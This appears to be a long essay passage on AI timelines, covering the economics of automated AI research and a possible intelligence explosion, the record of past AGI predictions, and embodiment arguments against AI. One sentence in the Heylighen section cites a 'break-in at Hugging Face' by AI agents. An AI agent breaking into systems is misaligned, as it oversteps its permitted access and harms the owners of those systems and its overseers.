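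### When ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) split economic growth into the number of researchers and the productivity of each. Across the industries, products and firms they examined, the number of researchers was rising while their productivity fell sharply. Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation* quotes their estimate that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years. Research effort must therefore double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5% a year, just to keep growth constant.

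Automated researchers could easily multiply faster than that. But ideas get harder to find because people have already found the easy ones, not because years have passed. A huge automated workforce would use up the easy ideas sooner, so the 13 years would shrink. The workforce therefore has to grow enough with each improvement in AI, however quickly those improvements come.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express this condition with a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then, leaving out a constant,

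dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1 − β).

The number λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers that the same chips can run. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises as software improves if r = λ/β is above 1. If r is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last.

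For three areas of AI research, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The average values behind them are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The value of λ is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although larger groups usually duplicate some work. Ord notes that λ is at most 1 in the theory behind the equation. Chan and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the high value. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99, just below the threshold.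 A proper estimate would probably change β as well, but a modest correction could reverse the forecast.

The uncertainty is large even without that correction, and for two of the three areas the 90% range for r extends below 1. Some omissions would shift the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they count researchers without allowing for the possibility that one genius is worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

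Taken literally, the equation with these values gives infinitely good software after about 19 months. Ord shows that this infinity comes from treating improvement as continuous, when each round of improvement takes time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI designs its own chips and every doubling of speed halves the time to the next. The steps take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. But if every step takes at least a week, only finitely many can fit before any given date, however large the gains.

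Ord therefore expects any intelligence explosion to have stages. Growth would accelerate while the self-improvement loop got shorter, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop reached its minimum length, and then level off. This would not be a singularity in Walsh's mathematical sense, but machines could still far surpass human intelligence.

### What automated research has achieved so far

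AI now does a substantial part of the work of developing AI. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

A 26% share would make the work as a whole only about 1.35 times as fast if AI did its part instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. AI also helps people with the rest, which may be why METR's estimate for Anthropic was higher, at about twice the earlier pace, counting all causes. A runaway would require the speed-up itself to keep growing without more people or chips, so a doubling alone is not enough. Chan and colleagues report that the gains have not reached that threshold, though they think newer systems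 are probably approaching it. Several of them work at OpenAI or Anthropic, which know the most about the trend but also have a stake in it.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of text, per day. A day's research takes a model about 500,000 tokens, so those computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This estimate assumes that expert-level AI researchers would cost no more to run than today's models.

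It also assumes that adding copies has the same effect as adding people. In a discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, a post about a paper written with Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a commenter objected that identical copies share the same blind spots, so a company staffed by them would be a "groupthink factory". The post's author replied that copies of one excellent engineer could retrain and specialise, whereas a company hiring more people has to settle for weaker candidates. Both effects are plausible, and they would change λ in opposite directions.

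Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If every useful experiment takes a hundredth of a laboratory's chips, the laboratory can run only a hundred at a time, whether it has a thousand researchers or a million. A million researchers might choose better experiments, but at some point better choices would no longer make up for the lack of chips.

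Whether that point is near depends on how large the experiments must be. Chan and colleagues say the limited data rule out an explosion from software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not solve the problem, because it would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs by the same factor. If small experiments reliably predict what works at large scale, computing power limits progress much less. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but nobody has shown that this works for every important idea. Erdil's doubts about progress without more chips therefore remain reasonable, even though AI is taking over more of the research.

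Training time also limits how quickly machines could improve themselves. The longest training runs take three months or more, which allows at most four full generations a year unless developers shorten the runs or keep improving the same model after its main training. Some tasks may also be hard to automate. A theoretical analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found that explosive growth could still occur if the automation of both software and hardware research advanced fast enough, but there is little evidence about which tasks would remain or how much they would slow the rest.

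Even a runaway in AI research might not spread to every ability. Chalmers distinguishes the ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, from the abilities people care about, which grow with it only if they are linked to it. A model can make millions of attempts at problems in mathematics and coding and learn from the ones that succeed, but in biology it may have to wait for cells to grow, which faster programming does not speed up.

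## The record of past predictions and what it proves

Nobody can yet check whether automated AI research will lead to runaway progress. But people have been predicting dates for human-level machines since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed without such a machine. Critics often conclude that today's forecasts will also fail. Whether that follows depends partly on what the early forecasters said and why they were wrong.

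### What the pioneers predicted

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave a talk in 1957 that he and his colleague Allen Newell published the next year. "There are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create," he said, and he expected them to handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future". He set no date for that, but he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty.

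Simon also wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this line to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced the early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. He thinks the context makes the claim milder, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in work such as handling rough surroundings and serving others face to face. This is a weak defence, because people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary, for example, may still do better to leave the typing to him. Simon still predicted, wrongly, that machines would be able to do every job by about 1980.

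Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A more extravagant prediction attributed to him is doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist made other mistakes, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor could travel about the moon for months. Minsky later said he had shared John McCarthy's view that AI might take from four to four hundred years, though Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing it before 1981.

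Good predicted later dates as time passed. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, 24 years away, give or take ten.

Muehlhauser concludes that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers have exaggerated it. The famous failed predictions come mostly from a few prominent people over about fifteen years, and most early AI papers did not discuss how fast the field would progress. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The largest group was right by most definitions of human-level AI. The boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems, and senior researchers warned then that exaggeration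 could bring on an "AI winter".

### Ninety-five dates

A larger sample gives a better idea of how forecasters behave. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered. Of these, 95 gave a timeline, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year for human-level AI. For example, he took the midpoint of a range, and if someone had predicted only a partial or a superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged.

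The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of them fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made (21 of the 62 that the paper classed as expert and 13 of the other 33). A common explanation is that predicting a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem important without risking embarrassment before retirement. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's.

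That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error, which Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had read as "expert" recorded how a person had reached the date, not whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the original finding.

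Sorting the forecasters by profession gives a different result. The table takes its median dates from *Group Differences in AI Predictions* by AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasts. It also includes a new analysis that Armstrong contributed to Grace's article.

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share predicting AI 10–25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% |
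| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% |

AGI researchers may know something others do not, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. The figures are also less representative than they look. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in an edited version of the database came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews.

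The tendency to predict AI in about twenty years remains in every group except the last. If forecasters in 1960, 1980 and 2000 all say "in twenty years", at most one of them can be right. This is a good reason to distrust a date offered without an argument, but a weaker objection to a forecast that follows from measurements, because a reader can check the measurements separately.

Armstrong and Sotala also explain why experience may not help people forecast AGI. Experts judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but AGI forecasters have neither advantage.

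### The Maes–Garreau law

Some critics suspect that forecasters choose dates early enough for new technology to save them from death. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, formulated this suspicion as the Maes–Garreau law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium. According to the law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall just inside the predictor's own lifetime.

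Kelly named the Maes-Garreau Law partly after Pattie Maes of MIT. In 1993 she collected public predictions that people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and compared the predicted dates with the forecasters' seventieth birthdays. The dates matched in every case, but she did not keep the data. Kelly's own check gave weaker support. Only about half the forecasters he found expected the Singularity before they died, even assuming they would live to 100.

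The Maes-Garreau law, which says that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, fails for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a second test. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their own life, a 30-year-old would expect it in about fifty years and a 70-year-old in about ten. The actual correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, almost zero.

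However, human-level AI would not necessarily save anyone's life, so the law might still hold for technologies that would. Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing are one case. In July 2026, Gefen (2026) reported in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that Kurzweil, then 78, expected "longevity escape velocity" around 2032, after which medicine would add at least one year of healthy life for every year that passed. An American man of 78 can expect to live roughly nine more years, until about 2035, so the forecast fits the law well.

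One case cannot establish a motive, and almost anything that a man of 78 expects soon will fall near the end of his life expectancy. Kurzweil also bases the date on an argument, that AGI will give people mastery of cell biology, and he set his date for human-level AI when he was about fifty. A more direct problem with the forecast is how much faster progress would have to become. In a passage that NAB Amplify quotes, he writes that progress now adds six or seven weeks to life expectancy each year. That rate would have to rise about eightfold by 2032 for his forecast to hold, yet Gefen finds that most of the relevant treatments are still in cell studies, animal trials or early tests on people.

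### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* makes predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, which others can score. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 and gave himself a score of 86%, counting 115 as correct and another 12, which were a year or two off, as "essentially correct". Luu notes in *Futurist predictions* that others often repeat this figure. For instance, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis presented the 147 as the predictions Kurzweil had made since the 1990s, although they were all for 2009 and came from one book.

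Outside assessors gave him about half that score. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, divided his predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. The volunteers could count a statement as true if it had happened by 2011. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest.

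Much of the gap comes from how people divide the text into predictions and interpret them. For example, the book predicts that people will harvest unused computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. A lenient judge might give credit for the harvesting alone, while a strict one would also require the brain-scale capacity. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with an 80% chance of being right, the whole has only a 51% chance. A discussion of the scores, *Assessing Kurzweil the results*, adds that "X is Y" might mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once.

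Kurzweil was also assessing his own predictions. Armstrong and colleagues inferred from the gap that he makes poor use of feedback, and they would trust his trend lines more than his judgement. They still found 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought likely by 2000. Open Philanthropy estimates that about 45% came true, although Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts.

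Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse. In Armstrong's follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), volunteers judged more than half of them strongly wrong. This is a reason to doubt his detailed picture of life in 2029, which was ten years further off when he wrote the book. It gives less reason to doubt his date for human-level AI, because several forecasters who use newer evidence now expect major milestones by then or sooner. Kurzweil says he has "gone from being an optimist to a pessimist, without changing my prediction".

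### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus offered an explanation of why capable researchers were so wrong in the 1950s and 1960s, which a count of hits and misses does not give. His 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, described a recurring pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He later used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating an early success as the first step on a continuous path to full intelligence, as if a man could reach the moon by climbing taller and taller trees. He credited the term to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation.

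Chess shows how progress can get harder. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examines every sequence six moves long has to consider 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. Looking twelve moves ahead multiplies the work by another 729 million. A program that plays passably by looking a few moves ahead cannot become a champion just by looking further, unless computers become enormously faster or someone finds a way to ignore most of the moves.

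In 1995 the AI textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) notes that they correctly predicted that machines would overtake human experts. Chess programs improved continuously from weak to strong, but that progress did not carry over to general intelligence. Some early researchers had believed that explaining great chess would explain the core of human thought, yet Deep Blue could beat Kasparov and do almost nothing else.

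The fallacy is therefore a reason to ask of any forecast whether a continuous path leads from the success it relies on to its goal. The answer depends on the goal. For METR's time horizons, long software tasks with checkable results do look like a continuation of short ones. Nobody has yet shown the same for research judgement, which was the models' weak point in Epoch AI's test on real work.

To show that a path is missing, a critic has to identify the gap, not just name the fallacy. Predicting the next word of a text also looked like a narrow exercise, and it led to systems that write software and prove theorems.

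### Scoring the sceptics

Dreyfus did try to say what machines could not do, but he set the limit too low. In his 1965 paper he wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and he twice told the story of a ten-year-old who had beaten one. Two years later he played a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT and lost badly. The mathematician Seymour Papert (1968), who had arranged the game, described it with relish in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Dreyfus protested that his sentence described existing programs and was not a prediction.

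Papert replied that Dreyfus had no basis for writing that "the boundary is near", whether or not Greenblatt's program was a significant development. If it was not, Dreyfus was only denying that machines would be superhuman, which was no objection to building ordinarily competent ones. If it was, his way of finding the limits of computers had just failed. Papert also accused him of treating the failure of one method as proof that no method could work, and of never asking what a computer a thousand or a million times larger might do.

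Papert was right about chess and about the importance of scale. But he also insisted that "there is no stagnation" in AI, and within about five years governments were cutting its funding because results had fallen so far short. Armstrong and colleagues think Dreyfus foresaw the main difficulties of the 1960s programs, including ambiguous language and the importance of context, and for the right reasons. His mistake was to turn them into permanent limits. Muehlhauser suggests that by "digital computer" he often meant one programmed with the methods of the time. Yet in a passage that Papert quotes, Dreyfus says that digital computers as a kind cannot behave intelligently, and today's language models run on digital computers. (His argument about bodily skill is separate, and chess does not test it.)

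Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was a less famous doubter but did better. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a machine in which no single component had a simple function and large groups of components worked together. This describes a neural network fairly well, although today's networks are programs on digital chips, not a new kind of hardware.

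On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. This makes his scepticism unusually easy to check. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that the predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. For example, he had thought a conversational agent with long-term memory might be on sale by 2025, but in January 2026 he judged that this was still some way off.

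Brooks also lists what he missed. He did not foresee large language models, or that SpaceX's total Falcon 9 launches would rise from 46 when he made his predictions to 582 eight years later. He had predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that it would come from work already in print. He counts this as correct, because language models took off in 2023 and the key paper had appeared in 2017. Brooks, like Kurzweil, benefits from grading his own predictions. A strict judge could mark this one wrong, because language models are a form of deep learning, as his own description of how they work makes clear.

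The form of Brooks's predictions also helps him. He often predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, which is wrong only if it happens sooner. Such predictions are still informative when other people expected the event earlier. Some readers called Brooks a pessimist for predicting that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, but their share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

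Brooks has had to decide how to judge a prediction when its meaning changes. In the summer of 2026, he explained in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he claims to have been right when companies deliver something that only resembles what they promised, such as driverless taxis that rely on remote human helpers. But he also loosened a definition to his own disadvantage, by agreeing to count those taxis as driverless when judging his prediction that no driverless taxi service would reach 50 large American cities before 2028, and he still expected to be right.

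Most of his successful predictions concern robots, vehicles and how quickly people adopt new technology. They support caution about physical skill and social change, but he made few dated predictions about abstract problem-solving, where AI has advanced fastest.

Other cautious forecasters have also underestimated growth, as Modis did when he put a ceiling on internet use. In a 2022 survey, 33 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on political questions, gave a median estimate of a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Their predictions about the growth of computing power for training AI have already proved wrong.

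### What past failure proves

The long list of failed dates for AGI shows that forecasters have been overconfident, but not how much longer AGI will take. Until AGI arrives, every predicted date that has passed will have been wrong, whether AGI is a century away or due next year.

It also matters whether the old reasons for failure still apply. The scientists who organised the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where AI got its name, hoped for a significant advance in one summer. Armstrong and colleagues think this forecast would have seemed the most reliable available, because it came from leading experts with a detailed plan. But one of the best computers of the time, the IBM 701, had about nine kilobytes of memory. The organisers also had no reason yet to suspect that understanding ordinary English would be much harder for a machine than advanced calculation. Hardware is no longer so limited,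 and computers now handle ordinary English well. The remaining obstacles are different ones, such as weak judgement and the shortage of chips for experiments.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that gives a rough idea of how much the failures alone can prove. Suppose AGI has the same unknown chance p of arriving in any year, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely. The chance of n years passing without AGI is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). Once n years have passed, the chance that another m will pass without it is

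(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

AGI has not arrived in the 70 years since 1956. The chance of another ten years without it is 71/81. Seventy years of failure are therefore compatible with a chance of about 12% (1 − 71/81) that AGI arrives in the next decade, without considering whether AI has made progress.

The 12% depends on two questionable choices. One is Laplace's starting point, which implies a 50% chance that AGI would arrive in the first year, a more optimistic estimate than even Simon's. If the first-year chance was 1 in 100, the same kind of calculation gives about 6% for the next decade. Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, which Sarma and colleagues include in their review of the field, addresses how to choose a sensible starting point.

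The other choice is to count years, which treats a year of work in 1960 as equal to a year of work now. But AI research has far more people and computing power today. If the next ten years bring as much research effort as the past seventy, they count as seventy more tries, and the chance rises to 1 − 71/141, or about 50%.

Evidence of progress also changes the result. Suppose the advances of the past few years are five times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is not. The odds of 10 to 71 become 50 to 71, so the 12% rises to 41%. The more cautious 6% rises to 23%. Someone who wants to stay near the original figure has to argue that AI would probably have made much the same progress by 2026 even if AGI were many decades away.

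## Whether intelligence needs a body

One such argument is that intelligence needs a body. If it does, a machine that learns from text could keep getting better at mathematics and programming without coming any closer to AGI, so its progress would be poor evidence about when AGI will arrive.

The argument draws on embodied cognition, the family of views that thinking depends on having and using a body. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied these views to forecasting in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which lists four fallacies that lead people to expect too much of AI too soon. The last is the belief that intelligence is "all in the brain". If she is right, forecasters who ask when computers will match the brain, as Moravec did, are considering only part of what makes people intelligent. Mitchell wrote more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Systems without bodies have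 since learned to do so much that critics now have to say which abilities these systems still cannot acquire.

### Three different claims

The claim that intelligence needs a body may mean that a mind can acquire its concepts only through one. A child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, so a machine that has only read about weight should have gaps in its understanding. This claim can be tested because it predicts particular failures. Engineers might fill the gaps by giving the machine cameras, arms or recordings of people's movements. If the claim is right, abilities that depend on the missing concepts will arrive later than forecast.

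Another claim is that the body is part of thinking itself. A person who turns a jigsaw piece around to see where it fits is doing some of her thinking with her hands. If most thinking were like this, a copy of a brain alone would not think as people do, and estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain would leave out the body's contribution. But a machine might reach the same results in another way, so this claim about human thinking undermines forecasts of what machines will do only if there is no other way.

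Some people go further and define intelligence as skilled coping with a real environment. By that definition, a sealed computer that proved every open theorem in mathematics would have no intelligence, and most forecasts of AGI would have to become forecasts about robots. But the computer would still have proved the theorems, and Good's loop could still start.

### Dreyfus on relevance and skill

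Dreyfus's best-known argument against AI combines these claims. He took it largely from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who tried to describe the world as people experience it. He was arguing against Newell and Simon's view that thinking consists of handling symbols according to formal rules. As Brey (2001) explains in *Hubert Dreyfus*, the argument starts from the observation that people who know something also know when to use it.

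Suppose a program has one rule that interprets "hot" as "at a high temperature" and another that interprets it as "spicy". It needs a third rule to choose between them, such as picking "spicy" when the text is about a peppery dish. But a text about Mexican food may also mention a hot plate, so this rule needs exceptions. The program then needs more rules to determine when the exceptions apply, and so on, with no obvious place to stop.

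Everyday problems are harder still, because nobody can list the relevant facts in advance. A driver who has locked her keys in the car may want the keys, the use of the car or just a way home. A slightly open window, a wire hanger in the street or a previous owner who kept a spare set may matter.

Heidegger's answer was that people do not begin with neutral facts and then work out which ones matter. A carpenter at work sees a hammer as something for driving nails, and during a break-in he sees it as a weapon. The situation as a whole comes first, and his needs and habits have already given it a meaning. From Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus took the idea that this ability belongs to a trained body. A beginner at chess follows rules of thumb, but a grandmaster sees the promising moves at a glance. The full argument runs:

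1. Using knowledge requires a sense of what is relevant.
2. Relevance depends on the whole situation, and rules for judging it would need further rules without end.
3. People avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and skills make some things stand out.
4. Computers have only rules, and they have no body or human world.
5. Computers can therefore succeed only in closed, formal domains such as logic.

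The history of rule-based AI supports the second step. In 1984 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat began a ten-year project called CYC to write down common sense as more than a million statements, such as "People normally wear underwear". The result had some commercial uses, but Brey reports that by 2001 nobody expected it to solve machine translation.

### What learning systems change

The argument fails at its fourth step for today's AI. A language model runs on a computer that follows rules of arithmetic, but nobody gives it rules about food and temperature. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the whole passage affects how it processes the word "hot". Because no one has to state when each rule applies, the regress never begins.

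This alternative is as old as Dreyfus's critique. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe how Frank Rosenblatt built networks of artificial neurons in the 1950s. Rosenblatt thought intelligent behaviour would be hard to specify and that building a device to learn it would be easier. By 1970 only a few poorly funded groups were still working on such networks, partly because of a critical book by Minsky and Papert. Their proofs covered only single-layer networks, but many readers took them to rule out the whole approach. The book thus helped to delay the kind of machine that would most weaken Dreyfus's argument.

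Dreyfus agreed that neural networks suited his view of the mind better than rules did, but he doubted that they would reach human intelligence. To apply past experience to new situations, a network has to distinguish the similarities that matter from those that don't. For example, if its training included only apples that people ate indoors, it would have to determine whether apples are also edible outdoors. Dreyfus thought a network would need something like the brain's complexity to generalise as people do, and a humanlike body to go through a human education.

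Size turned out to be an engineering problem, and models got much of their education second-hand, from text. In 2001 Brey listed four things that no program could do: understand language well enough to answer open questions about a text, interpret images, steer a robot through messy surroundings, and solve creative problems. Models without bodies now answer open questions about texts and pictures, and their discoveries in cryptography surely count as solving creative problems. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, judge that recent advances have exceeded even optimistic forecasts. Steering a robot is the only task on Brey's list that inherently requires a body, and it is still difficult in messy surroundings.

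The problem of relevance partly remains. In Epoch AI's test on real research, the models often missed the most important findings, and Dreyfus could fairly call that a failure to see what matters. But the test does not show that a body would help. Developers train models heavily on tasks with checkable answers, and importance is hard to check, which would also explain the weakness. A follower of Dreyfus would have to show that a body can correct this weakness when better training on judgement cannot.

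### Heylighen's brain in a vat

Heylighen, who doubted that self-improvement would run away, also argued that a machine without a body could not become superintelligent at all. His 2012 reply to Chalmers, *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, can be set out in five steps:

1. Brains evolved to control action.
2. Intelligence is therefore a matter of feedback with the world, in which an organism acts, senses what happens and corrects itself.
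3. An AI sealed inside a computer, like a brain kept alive in a vat, lacks this feedback.
4. A sealed AI therefore cannot make itself superhumanly intelligent.
5. Superhuman intelligence can emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which Heylighen calls the Global Brain.

What brains evolved to do does not determine what they can do now, just as people play pianos with hands that evolved long before pianos existed. But Heylighen's point about feedback is good even without the appeal to evolution, because a system that never learns whether it was right cannot correct its mistakes.

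But an AI can get feedback without a body. A program that writes software can run it and read the error messages, and a proof checker rejects a faulty proof within seconds. AI agents aren't sealed off from the outside world either, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Heylighen's argument works better as an argument that AI's speed is limited, since an AI still has to wait for experiments on living cells, or for chips to become available to run its own experiments.

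The final step, from feedback to a network that includes people, needs a further premise, because a single robot, or an AI in charge of its own laboratory, would also be in constant contact with the world. Heylighen's description does fit AI in 2026, which depends on people for its training text, its chips and many of its experiments. Good's argument raised the question of whether AI must always depend on people in this way.

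### Whether a body can be built in

Chalmers replies that if a body and a culture are crucial to intelligence, "AI can simply build them in". Engineers could put the AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or they could simulate the body and its physical and cultural environment along with the brain. Simulation would take more computing power, but he thinks the argument would otherwise be unchanged.

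In the same article, Chalmers estimates the delay in reply to the critic Arkady Plotnitsky, who had suggested that the brain might be too complex to copy. Chalmers thinks people will probably be able to simulate individual brain cells very well by 2100. He allows "another century" for any remaining structure inside the cells and in the brain as a whole, and one more "for embodiment and environmental interactions". On these assumptions, which he calls conservative and "seat-of-the-pants", the copy would be ready around 2300.

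Accepting this reply therefore means conceding that AI would take longer to arrive. Another hundred years would not affect Chalmers's conclusion, because he claimed only that AI would arrive within centuries. A delay that long would rule out Kurzweil's date of 2029 if machine intelligence had to come from copying a brain, as he originally expected. The concession has little bearing on systems that learn from text, because they do not copy a brain cell by cell and so have no missing body to simulate. Their delay depends on which abilities turn out to need physical experience and how quickly machines can get it.

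Robots might gain bodily experience quickly. A child who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about 58,000 hours of experience by the age of ten. A single robot running day and night would need almost seven years to collect as much, but a thousand robots that pooled their data would need about two and a half days. Their pooled experience would still differ from a childhood, because what a child tries on one day depends on what she learned the day before.

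Bruiger (2018) argues in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* that embodiment is "a history of relations with an environment", shaped by natural selection, and that it may be impossible to duplicate. On this view, connecting a mind to sensors and motors does not embody it, and a robot has no more of a body in the relevant sense than a desktop computer has. He also doubts that a simulation would help, since it contains only what its designers know about nature, and they can never prove that their model is complete.

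The point about simulation is a fair warning to anyone who trains robots in virtual worlds, but it doesn't apply to Chalmers's other option, a robot in the real world. The point about history is weaker than it seems. If only natural selection can produce embodiment, no machine will ever have it, whatever the machine can do. To show that this limits a machine's competence, Bruiger would still need to name a task at which a robot with good sensors and long experience must fail. His argument is stronger against the idea that a machine would have needs and values of its own, which is a separate question from competence.

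### Vats, paralysis and colour

Brey uses the brain in a vat to argue against the view that the body is part of all thinking. It seems possible in theory that a brain removed from its body and kept alive in a laboratory could go on reasoning. A defender of that view can answer that the laboratory would have to supply everything the body did, including blood, hormones and signals that responded to the brain's commands, and that this equipment would amount to a substitute body. The answer is reasonable, but a defender who gives it concedes most of what Chalmers wants, because it implies that anything that does the same job can replace a body.

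Cases of severe paralysis help test whether thinking requires a body. After a stroke left the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby almost completely paralysed, he dictated a memoir by blinking one eye. His case shows that composing a book does not require moving the body, but he had used his body normally for over forty years, so it does not show that someone could learn to think without one. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan's case is harder to reconcile with the embodied view. Cerebral palsy left him from birth with little control over anything but his head and eyes, yet he wrote an award-winning autobiography with a stick attached to his forehead.

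Brey thinks Dreyfus was inclined to accept the idea that abstract thought grows out of skilled movement. Nolan's life is evidence against that idea, but not against the need for a body of some kind, because Nolan could see, hear and feel, and other people moved him, fed him and talked to him.

People blind from birth cannot perceive colour by sight or touch, yet studies find that they can represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. They must have learned most of this from language, so a person can acquire a concept without the sense it seems to depend on. But they do have other senses, and someone who knows how a warm or rough surface feels already has a model for the idea that a surface can look red. To find out what language can teach a learner with no senses at all, researchers have studied language models.

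### What language models know about the senses

Grounding is the link between a word and the things or experiences it is about. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, is the largest comparison of models and people on this question. The researchers asked four models to rate 18 features of about 4,400 words that thousands of people had already rated. Seven features, such as how exciting or pleasant a thing is, were not about any particular bodily experience. Six were about senses, including smell and touch, and five were about movements of body parts, such as the legs.

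People's ratings differ, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between one person and another as their standard. A model met the standard for a feature unless there was clear evidence that it agreed with people less than they agreed with one another.

| Type of feature | Example | Tests passed, all four models |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | How exciting is it? | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | How much do you experience it by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
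| Motor | How much do you experience it by moving your legs? | 2 of 20 |

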